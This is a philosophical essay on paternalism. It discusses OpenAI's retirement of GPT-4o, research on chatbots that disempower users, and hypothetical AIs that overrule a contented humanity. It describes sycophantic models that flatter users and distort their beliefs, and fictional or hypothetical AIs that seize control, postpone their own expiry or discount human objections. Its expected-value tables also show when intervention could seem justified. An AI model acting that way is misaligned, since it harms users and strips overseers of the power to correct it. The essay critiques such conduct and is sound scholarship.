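People who call a contented population immature are using the same argument, even if they mean it kindly. Anyone who wants to treat adults as children should at least accept a test of maturity given by someone else. In *On Liberty* itself, Mill mocks the man who never worries that the causes that made him a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking, a worry that officials of the East India Company also had reason to share.

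### Being right without being the boss

The political philosopher David Estlund identifies the missing step in such reasoning in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His reply to someone who claims authority because she knows best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political questions have true answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this entitles them to rule.

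Estlund allows that some people may rule others, but only with a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Even if we agreed that the wise should govern, we would still have to say who they are, and people could reasonably reject any list. They could reject a list of the well educated, for example, because educated people may share biases that outweigh what they have learned. The weak point in his argument is the word "qualified", because a perfectionist will want to disqualify people who see nothing wrong with a life of push-pin, just as Billingham's perfectionist imagined citizens who already agreed on some judgments about the good life.

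Knowledge can help give someone authority in an emergency. Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger says he does not accept her authority, but Estlund thinks he is under it anyway because it is wrong of him to reject it in those circumstances. Her authority depends on there being injured people who need help as well as on her training, and it ends when the ambulances arrive. A contented society is not in an emergency in any ordinary sense.

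Even if an expert has no general right to rule contented people, others may still have a claim to intervene. They could speak, make offers, guarantee that members can leave the community, compel education, or force adults to live differently. Each needs a stronger claim than the one before.

**Experts** can claim a right to give advice and offer alternatives. Mill's competent judges might recommend poetry to everyone without gaining any right to assign it. In *On Liberty* he argues that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so when society overrules her, it relies on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit her case. He allows an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. This would justify stopping contented people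 from doing something whose physical dangers they did not know about, but not from living in a way that they understand and like.

**A democratic majority** can do more, because its members have to share roads, taxes and schools. Wisconsin's voters could claim some authority over Amish schooling because the Amish were fellow citizens who could also vote, whereas Parliament had no such claim over Bengal, where nobody could vote in its elections. But a contented majority would usually vote to stay as it is, and Sypnowich's appeal to democratic debate had the same problem.

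**Affected outsiders** have the best claim to use force, but only to protect themselves. If a contented society poisoned its neighbours' river, the neighbours could compel it to stop, and this would not be paternalism. They could not compel it to produce great novels merely because they would enjoy reading them. The case is harder if the society could easily develop a vaccine for its neighbours but chooses not to make the effort. The neighbours might have a claim to its help, but a duty to help with a vaccine would leave its people free to spend the rest of their time as they pleased.

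Dissenting members can speak about their own lives with an authority no expert has. They can demand the freedom to leave, publish, teach willing pupils and receive help from abroad, and they may use force against anyone who locks them in. They may also claim a fair share of what everyone owns, such as a few acres for birches. But their dissatisfaction doesn't give them the right to impose their preferred way of life on satisfied neighbours.

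Compelling people for their own good is regularly justified only when they are children. Parents usually have the best claim to do it, because they know and love the child. But she is not their property, so a state can require them to have her taught to read, judge evidence and recognize that people live in other ways. Once she is old enough to have her own views, she should also be able to state them where her parents cannot punish her. The authority to compel her gradually ends as she grows up, so a government may require her to study mathematics at twelve but not at forty.

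**A person's other selves**, such as her earlier self or a better-informed one, have the most unusual claim to overrule her. Someone about to join a contented community might tell friends to fetch her out after ten years, whatever she says then. Millum gives an example that counts against following such instructions. Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but he agrees today, and today's answer decides whether Bailu may borrow it. If the woman is competent and wants to stay, the same reasoning favours her present wish over both her earlier instructions and what she would want if she knew more. Her friends should therefore give her the information and let her decide.

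Her instructions have more force if, like Odysseus instructing his crew, she wrote them because she foresaw that something like soma would destroy her judgment. They might then justify taking her away until the drug wears off. But they could never bind her daughter, just as a founding generation cannot consent on behalf of its descendants.

### When nobody lives outside

These arguments are harder to apply if the contented community is the whole human race. An Amish woman who leaves can settle elsewhere in America, and Kukathas's theory depends on such a wider society to receive her. In a uniform world, a dissatisfied member would have nowhere to go, even with a right to leave. Mill's conditions would also give odd results. A united humanity would automatically satisfy two of them, because it could not attack other nations and its sufferers could not ask other communities for help. It would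 fail the remaining one, freedom to leave, however generous its laws were.

People in a uniform world would also lose much of their chance to learn from others. Even Amish children see cars go past the farm and know that other people live differently. In *On Liberty* Mill attributed Europe's progress to the variety of its peoples, and he warned it against becoming like China, which he thought had stood still for so long that only foreigners could improve it. His account of China was a caricature, and it shows how readily he endorsed rule by outsiders. But if he was right that a uniform civilization rarely changes itself, a uniform world would probably stay as it was, because there would be no foreigners to change it.

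Nobody outside humanity could correct a contented humanity's mistakes. That might be a reason to give somebody emergency powers over it, but it is at least as strong a reason not to. If a group, a company or an AI overruled all of humanity and turned out to be wrong, nobody would be left to appeal to. The people of a conquered country, by contrast, can appeal to other governments, flee abroad or wait for the conqueror to weaken relative to its rivals.

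A better response is to keep some outsiders, like the many groups and cultures in Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia. A contented humanity could preserve this variety by letting communities govern themselves on their own land, setting land aside for new ones, and forbidding any community to absorb the others. Nobody would have to live in a community she disliked. But some communities would treat their members badly, as Mill thought the Mormons did, and the others would have to decide when to step in.

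It might also fail because nobody wanted to be different. If every community drifted into the same pleasures and the land for new ones went unused, people who wanted another kind of life would have to come from the next generation, and schooling would matter more than it did in Wisconsin. Amish children who leave school after the eighth grade can still learn about other ways of life from the society around them, but children in a uniform society would have only lessons and archives. Their parents would therefore have a weaker case for cutting those lessons short.

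## OpenAI withdraws a model that its users loved

A company can't enforce a law against its customers, as Wisconsin did against the Amish fathers, but it can take away something they love. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched the language model GPT-5 and removed several older models from its chatbot, ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which most users had talked to by default. The software developer Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint about the launch.

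### Removal, return and retirement

Some users felt that they had lost a companion. *ChatGPT is bringing back 4o as an option because people missed it* quotes one who wrote that GPT-4.5, another of the removed models, "genuinely talked to me" and was "my only friend". OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

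The protest worked quickly. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch how many did so before deciding how long to keep older models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users had filled an online question-and-answer session with complaints. On 12 August Altman made GPT-4o a standard option for everyone who paid for ChatGPT, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* quotes his promise of "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

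On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT fifteen days later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* put the number of weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that would be 700,000 people. The true number may be lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week. But if OpenAI counted all its users, the percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among paying users, the only ones who could choose it.

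Three days before GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users' efforts to replace it. OpenAI kept offering the model to software developers for the time being, so people with technical skill could still use it.

### Which reasons were paternalistic

Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, whether an act is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A company that withdraws a product to save money is not being paternalistic, however much its customers suffer, but it may be if it does so because it thinks they are better off without the product.

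OpenAI gave no paternalistic reason for retiring GPT-4o. It said that its newer models had improved in personality and let users adjust their warmth, that nearly everybody had moved to them, and that retiring old models allowed it to concentrate on those most people use. It did not mention lawsuits or harm to third parties, but those reasons would not have been paternalistic either. Avoiding lawsuits protects the company, although the laws behind them may exist to protect users, and preventing harm to third parties protects people other than the user, such as a woman whose husband has learned from a chatbot to suspect her.

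An earlier episode is more mixed. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them without good reason. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew the update after four days. The company explained that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which can endanger both users and the people they are angry with. OpenAI also called the answers "disingenuous". Someone who asks for an honest opinion and receives flattery has not got what she asked for. Except for users who wanted the flattery, correcting the model is therefore more like repairing a faulty product than overruling their tastes.

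Altman came closer to paternalism in a long post shortly after GPT-5 launched (transcribed in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He wrote that it would be bad if people thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it was nudging them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". He also said it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. But he would be proud of a product that people relied on heavily if their satisfaction with their lives rose over the years.

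By adding "however they define it", Altman avoids perfectionism and judges users' lives by their own standards, much as Sen appealed to what the Bengal widows would value on fearless reflection. A person who wants to stop and can't already disapproves of the habit herself. But TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* also quotes his plan to "treat adult users like adults", which he said would sometimes include pushing back to ensure they got what they "really want". A company that decides what its customers really want can justify a great deal of interference, as a reformer could with Baber's definition of a preference.

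Later in 2025, OpenAI began switching some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 even when the user had picked GPT-4o. Angry users campaigned under the hashtag #StopAIPaternalism. They had a better case than people who objected to GPT-4o's retirement. Nobody has a right to be sold the same product forever, but OpenAI was still selling access to GPT-4o and overriding the user's choice of it in particular conversations, presumably for the user's own protection. The charge of paternalism would fail only where the user seemed likely to hurt someone else.

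### Conversations that users liked

It is hard to tell from outside whether GPT-4o's admirers were right about what was good for them. A study of another chatbot gives some idea of how liking a conversation can differ from benefiting by it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain give Anthropic as their own affiliation. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

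- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit her values.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press her to put economic needs first when she does not really believe they come first. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she then sends. The definition does not favour either side of the dispute over the forest. Sharma and colleagues think that each person has to discover her own values, and they warn that an AI that substitutes its judgments for hers risks disempowering her, even if the intentions behind it are good. Rawls's grass counter would pass their test if he knew the facts and counted because he valued counting.

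A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One of Anthropic's models first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, a severe rating meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion. For value judgments, it meant that users systematically handed their moral questions to Claude, and for actions, that they let it make many decisions across their lives.

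The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings. This is a generous test on a four-step scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one step in all but the severe cases.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

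The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. In one group of about fifty cases, people sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

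To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up for such conversations with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
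| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The researchers often identified distorted values and actions by the user's regret, so their method partly guarantees the low ratings in the last column. People who adopt a false belief usually do not know it is false, which would explain why the ratings for false beliefs stayed high.

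A thumbs up is good evidence that a user was pleased when she clicked it, but poor evidence of her considered judgment. She rates the conversation before she knows what will come of it and without seeing a more candid answer, and she may be relying on a belief that the chatbot has distorted. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But the high ratings do not show that these users were mistaken. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. For example, a shy man may still want a chatbot to write his love letters after he has thought it over.

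These clicks matter because companies use them in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the April 2025 update. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train the chatbot. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often disempowering ones appeared. Training of this kind may therefore not worsen the problem, but it does not solve it.

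The campaign to keep GPT-4o is better evidence of considered judgment than a click, because its members could compare the model with its successors, and some still wanted it after six months. But people who had become dependent on GPT-4o would have behaved the same way. Altman's remark suggests that we could distinguish judgment from dependence by asking people whether they would like to use the chatbot less.

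### Guidance that users ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a layered hierarchy for resolving conflicts between instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on reasoning about ethics than on prohibitions. Both documents also describe the character the model should have. OpenAI added the directive "love humanity" to the Model Spec in December 2025, and Anthropic's constitution calls for honesty and care.

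These approaches carry somewhat different risks of paternalism. Under a hierarchy of instructions, a user can at least find out whose instructions outrank hers. A chatbot that reasons about what is good for her can be more helpful when she asks for the wrong thing, but it has more room to replace her view with its own. In its January 2026 statement, OpenAI promised fewer "preachy" answers, fewer unnecessary refusals and more freedom for adults.

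Both companies have consulted the public. About a thousand people helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's experiments. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Rejecting them may have been wise, but a company that keeps the final decision for itself has not given anyone else the standing to decide.

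Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm. They call for AI systems that also actively support human and ecological flourishing, but recognize that this could become paternalistic. To prevent that, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. A man who tells a chatbot to discourage him from writing to his ex-wife at midnight has consented to guidance. If the company decided on its own that he should get over her, it would be imposing a goal on him. Anyone who prefers a system that simply follows instructions should be free to have one.

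The distinction works well for one man and one habit, but it is harder to apply to the making of the models. Laukkonen and colleagues also want developers to select training text that exemplifies flourishing, because a model acquires much of its moral competence early in training. Users cannot consent to that selection, since developers make it before anyone has used the model, and everyone who uses it later gets the result as a default. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want many different models that communities can adapt, with many legitimate centres of oversight. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values". A variety of models would let people choose between influences, but it could not free them from influence.

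They leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, and suggest individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. Several of them work for AI companies. They also ask when a system may put a user's long-term flourishing ahead of what she says she wants. Their own distinction seems to answer part of this. A system may argue with a user who has not asked for guidance, as a friend might, but it may not enforce goals that she has not adopted.

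### A mode for long-term well-being

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. A user could choose a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach would briefly explain any pushback by referring to her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. The paper cites studies in which people readily followed personal advice from AI without any improvement in their well-being, and in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

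Anderson and colleagues compare such an assistant to a parent who does not grant every request for candy, a therapist who does not accept every story a client tells, and a mentor who does not praise every idea. The comparison to a parent suits adults poorly, for the same reason that Ord's comparison of humanity to an uneducated child does. The comparison to a therapist is better, because the client has come for help and can stop coming.

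They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to the user's choice, the stated reasons for any pushback, and her freedom to switch the mode off. This answer works well under Dworkin's definition because she has consented. It also largely satisfies Quong's definition, because any low opinion of her willpower is her own. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. If an app opened in coach mode and hid the switch three menus down, users would have little real choice.

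The same reliance on consent limits what the proposal can do. Someone who loved GPT-4o because it agreed with her is unlikely to pick a coach. The mode would mainly help people who are already dissatisfied with their habits and leave contented people alone. An anti-paternalist should welcome this, but the mode would do little to address the concern of a perfectionist who thinks contented people are missing something.

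The measure of success raises a more difficult problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest tracking regret, clarity and progress towards goals over days or weeks, together with questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A contented population would score very well on that scale. A company could also reduce regret by training its model either to help people make better decisions or to make them pleased with whatever they had decided. Users' reports might look the same in both cases.

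In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies that design chatbots to act like trusted advisers should owe users the same duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients, including loyalty, privacy and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. He thinks such a chatbot could refuse to give advice on self-harm but still answer a question about vaping, perhaps with a warning.

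Erickson's rule on conflicts of interest would have been useful when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Platformer assumes that companies push users towards the cheapest option whenever they can, and customers can't easily check whether a company that talks about their well-being is also saving money. A duty of disclosure would presumably require the company to tell them.

### How far the analogy goes

The users of GPT-4o resemble the people of a contented future in that they liked what they had, wanted to keep it, and heard from other people that it might be bad for them. But they were a small minority in a society that disagreed about chatbots. Friends, journalists and rival companies could tell either the users or OpenAI that they were wrong.

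Users could also complain, and OpenAI gave way within a day, but only to paying users, and it retired the model six months later. They could also cancel their subscriptions and go to a competitor. That was easier for people who wanted any good chatbot than for those who wanted GPT-4o in particular, which only OpenAI could supply. The right to leave an Amish community has a similar weakness.

The users could also have turned to courts and legislators, though a lawsuit might not have achieved much. Erickson notes that a chatbot currently has no fiduciary duty to its users, so a user who complained that OpenAI had neglected her best interests could not rely on one. But she could ask her representatives to create such a duty. The people of a uniform contented world could not count on any of these remedies if an AI with power over the whole society decided to change their lives.

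OpenAI also needed no authority over its users to withdraw GPT-4o, because it owned the product and only stopped offering it. Those users remained free to talk to another chatbot, to a friend or to nobody. So even if OpenAI was entitled to retire the model and its users are better off, it does not follow that anyone may overrule a contented population.

The case is a better guide to choices made before people have adapted to a change. When a company adjusts the warmth of a model that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week, it affects what they come to expect from a conversation. GPT-4o's users objected because the change came overnight and they remembered what they had lost. If OpenAI had made the model slightly cooler or more flattering each week for a year, many of them might have adjusted without noticing, and new users would have had nothing to compare it with.

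## An AI that overrules a contented population

OpenAI could change what its users talked to but not redesign the users themselves. A far more powerful AI might judge that a contented society was wasting its future and remake that society without asking. Nobody has built such an AI, but two science-fiction stories help show what would be objectionable about it, because the powerful party in both means well.

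In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, small black robots that call themselves humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, finds one in his office asking him to sign over his property in exchange for its service. When he says he would rather run his own business, it answers, "You have no choice, really." It makes no threats, and the humanoids offer every household a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen gets a humanoid and quits because it tells him he no longer has to work. The bank stops lending to Underhill after seeing the new firm's assets. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that machines will soon do all of it.

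By the end, the humanoids supervise everything and operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, who invented the humanoids after a war destroyed his planet, tries to stop them and fails. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids then explain that a brain tumour had made Sledge believe he was their creator. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, since he has nothing left to do.

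Unlike the humanoids, which overrule discontented people to make them safe and happy, a perfectionist AI would overrule happy people to make them flourish. But it would need the same power and could explain objections away as easily. Once the humanoids treat Sledge's dissent as a symptom, nothing he says can count against them, and an AI that treated contentment as a symptom would be just as hard to correct.

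In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their own young. The Super Happy People, who are much more powerful than humans, want to end suffering by altering human minds. The first part of the story, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, is set in a future where "AI never worked", so the Super Happy People are not machines, but the humans are about as helpless against them as a contented population would be against a superior AI.

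The aliens propose a compromise that would change all three species. According to reader comments on the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, humans would lose physical pain and embarrassment, and the Super Happy People would take up art and humour. One reader calls this preposterously one-sided, arguing that alien jokes are worth almost nothing to people who would lose their identity. The aliens, however, object that human parents let children suffer pain they never agreed to. In one of the story's two endings, the changes go ahead. In the other, an officer stuns the captain, and the crew destroy a human colony's star to cut the aliens off from Earth.

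Readers may side with the crew for either of two reasons. They may think humans have a right to refuse, in which case contented people have the same right to refuse an AI's attempts to improve them. Or they may think a life without pain would be shallow, which is a perfectionist judgment that the AI might share. Readers who side with the crew only for the second reason don't yet have an objection to an AI that overrules a contented population.

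### What people would want if they knew more

The humanoids and the Super Happy People act on their own idea of what is good for humans. An AI could instead act on what people would want if they understood more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superhuman AI should start from what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not. If those wishes were for a different kind of AI, or none, it would replace itself or shut down.

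Yudkowsky explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands him box A has done what he said but has not really helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's implicit wish for box B his volition. A contented man who has never heard a string quartet may be in Fred's position if he would love quartets.

Most volitions are harder to work out than Fred's. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to his present self. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard it explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how great the distance could be by contrasting a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief,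 with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. If the hunter's improved self turned out to care about that question, the hunter could hardly recognize the wish as his own.

Yudkowsky thinks friends should depart only slightly from each other's stated wishes. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people guess badly at one another's deeper wishes and are too fond of meddling. He also has personal reasons for this view. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says the most painful memories of his life are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf.

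He does not hold a superhuman AI to the same rule. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. The comparison is persuasive when the wish gets Fred killed. It is less persuasive for a population that has heard the case for a more ambitious life and turned it down, because these people are in no danger and will probably never regret their choice.

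Extrapolation also gives an AI the most authority in cases where it could persuade people instead of overruling them. If contented people would readily agree to a change once they heard the reasons, the AI can give them the reasons. If they would agree only after decades of re-education, or after becoming cleverer and different people, an AI that overrules them can hardly claim to act for the people they are now. An exception is when there is no time to explain, as with the man about to step onto Mill's unsafe bridge, or perhaps a society about to destroy its last seeds.

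Yudkowsky's own safeguards would tend to restrain such an AI. He suggests that distant volitions should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. He thinks an 80 per cent chance that our far-off improved selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. An AI that followed this rule might stop the neighbours in the plastic world from burning the birch seeds, but it would not make them plant any. An anti-paternalist could accept much of that. But later in the paper he stops treating these safeguards as fixed starting points, because they might make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to correct.

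Yudkowsky's proposal partly escapes the elitism charge, because he dislikes giving wiser people more weight and wants to extrapolate everyone's wishes. But wishes would count for more if they were strong and clear. A strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent, so in a placid society a few passionate lovers of tragedy might outweigh a majority that was merely comfortable. The programmers would also have to define what it means to know more or to grow up together, and Yudkowsky admits that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

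A perfectionist cannot rely on extrapolation either, because extrapolation starts from people as they are. Huxley's Deltas might be furious or grateful to learn how the recordings taught them to love their caste. If the recordings also produced their wish to be better people, the AI may conclude that they want more soma.

People overruled by such an AI might never learn why. Yudkowsky guesses that it should neither argue with humanity nor show its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophy. He says it would have no moral authority and nobody would have to change their opinions to suit it. This is modest, but it still leaves people with a ruler they may disagree with and cannot question or stop. Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off before it starts work, but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer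 only yes or no.

He also warns that even a very good future would horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800. If so, contented people's horror at an AI's plan would be weak evidence that the plan was bad. But their horror is also one of the few signs that could alert the AI to a mistake, so an AI that learned to discount it would be more dangerous.

### How sure the AI would have to be

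An AI might compare outcomes without considering what people would want. Suppose, for illustration, that on a scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1, stagnation is worth 0.4, a successful intervention 0.9 and a failed one 0.05. If *p* is the probability of success, intervening has an expected value of 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which equals 0.4 when *p* is 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41 per cent. An AI that cared only about expected value could therefore overrule everybody to carry out a plan that was more likely to fail than to succeed.

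Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Further assumption | Value of leaving people alone | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 41% |
| Overriding people's autonomy costs 0.2, whether or not the plan works | 0.40 | 65% |
| The society has a 30% chance of later reaching 0.9 unaided | 0.55 | 82% |
| Goods that people do not endorse add nothing, so success is worth at most 0.4 | 0.55 | No chance is high enough |

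The 0.2 subtracted for overruling people is the most artificial of these figures. Someone who thinks people have a right to run their own lives will say that no benefit, however large, justifies overruling them. For her, the example fails at the second row because it treats that wrong as something a benefit can outweigh. A consequentialist may object instead that the 0.9 already accounts for any damage to people's autonomy, so subtracting 0.2 counts the damage twice.

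A 30 per cent chance of improving unaided could be a reasonable estimate even for a stagnant society. If the society had only a 1 per cent chance in each century of starting to improve, its chance would reach 30 per cent in about 3,600 years, a short time in a future that could last a billion years. Small chances add up unless something keeps the society as it is. So the AI would have to explain what made the stagnation permanent before it could claim that people would never leave it by themselves.

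The last row applies the strict form of the endorsement constraint to people who never come to value what the AI gives them. Even certain success would be worth no more than the 0.4 they already had, and overruling them would subtract from that. Their grandchildren might come to value what the AI provides, and unless the AI had conditioned them to, the constraint would no longer prevent it from counting as a benefit to them.

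A failed intervention could also leave a world worth less than 0.05. If it produced a miserable world worth −0.5, the AI would need an 89 per cent chance of success under the third row's assumptions. Such an estimate would be hard to justify, because no AI would have overruled a civilization before and so it would have no record against which to check its forecasts. If it reconsidered the matter every year, its estimate would probably rise above the threshold by mistake sooner or later, and one such mistake would be enough to make it intervene.

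### Machine and human paternalists

Human beings have a poor record of improving other people by force, as Mill's employer, the East India Company, showed in India. An AI might do worse for several reasons, most obviously its scale. Wisconsin's dispute with the Amish concerned a few hundred children, while Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people already use standalone AI systems each month. A change that reaches everyone isn't necessarily bad, as clean water shows, but it leaves nobody with whom to compare the results. An AI could begin with one city, though it would then be experimenting on the people who lived there.

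Permanence is a more serious worry. Human paternalists die, lose elections or run out of money, and Britain eventually left India. In Williamson's story, one great brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, and it "never dies or sleeps or forgets." Builders could give an AI an expiry date, but an AI with the power to remake a society could presumably postpone that date if it judged that this was best for people.

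A humanoid tells Underhill that he is free to consult his own attorney. That evening Sledge reports that his attorneys are closing down because the humanoids have stopped business in the capital. Human tyrants also close courts and leave people with no appeal, but they need clerks, police and soldiers, some of whom may refuse or change sides. An AI that did all those jobs itself would not need anyone's cooperation.

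Human officials also make different mistakes in different places. Pennsylvania found a compromise on Amish schooling that Wisconsin refused, so each state could have learned from the other. Since a single brain runs every humanoid, they would all make the same mistake at once and none would notice it. Uniformity can make mistakes quicker to repair. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update for everyone after four days, but people outside the model had noticed the problem and the company had the power to act. A contented humanity under one AI might neither notice a mistake nor have the power to correct it.

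An AI might also be a better paternalist than a human, most obviously because it could know more. An AI that had talked to a woman every day for thirty years would not need the general presumptions that Mill distrusted. It might correctly predict that she would love the violin or gardening if she learned either. But it could not infer from those predictions which love was worth more, or whether either was worth disturbing her for. However much it knew, it would still owe her an answer to Estlund's question about what makes it boss.

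An AI ruler might have no interests of its own, unlike the East India Company, which profited from the people it governed. The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" seem to want Underhill's property only because taking over private businesses is the most efficient way to serve everyone. Selflessness therefore gives people little protection, since a ruler devoted to their welfare may have as much reason to take control of everything as a greedy one. People can sometimes buy off a greedy ruler, but Underhill has nothing to offer the humanoids. Even an AI with no interests of its own would also get its goals from its developers, who do have interests.

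Patience is an advantage if the AI uses it to wait. Human reformers want results within their lifetimes, while an AI could leave a music school open for a thousand years. But it could also change people so slowly that they never noticed. People can resist an impatient reformer because they can see what he is doing.

### People whom an AI already governs

In the cases so far, the contented people live their own lives until the AI interferes. Suppose instead that an AI made them contented, as the humanoids did in Two Rivers, and still keeps them that way. It chooses what they see, settles their quarrels and removes whatever might disturb them. If it "leaves them alone", it continues to do all this. Someone who objects on grounds of autonomy to overruling these people has to explain why this arrangement deserves protection.

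In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to answer to her interests and opinions, even if he never uses that power. A slave with a kindly master may do as she likes all day, but only with his permission, so Pettit concludes that she is not free. On this view, an all-powerful AI dominates the people under it, and they are not free either, however gently it treats them.

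In the illustrative example, the penalty of 0.2 then applies to both options. The value of leaving people alone drops from 0.55 to 0.35, and the chance of success that an intervention needs drops from 82 per cent to 59 per cent. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that doing nothing is neutral. But the two penalties may not be equal, because an AI that remakes people's lives against their wishes interferes with them as well as dominating them. If the penalty were 0.1 for domination alone and 0.2 for both together, an intervention would need a 71 per cent chance of success.

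Domination is also a poor argument for replacing one plan for people's lives with another, because the AI would dominate them as much in a world of symphonies as in a world of push-pin. The argument supports giving up control instead. If the AI intervened by handing power back, only the option of leaving things as they were would carry the 0.2 penalty, and the threshold would fall to 35 per cent. The other figures might change too, since people who have never governed themselves could do it badly, and an AI that withdrew overnight might leave them without food.

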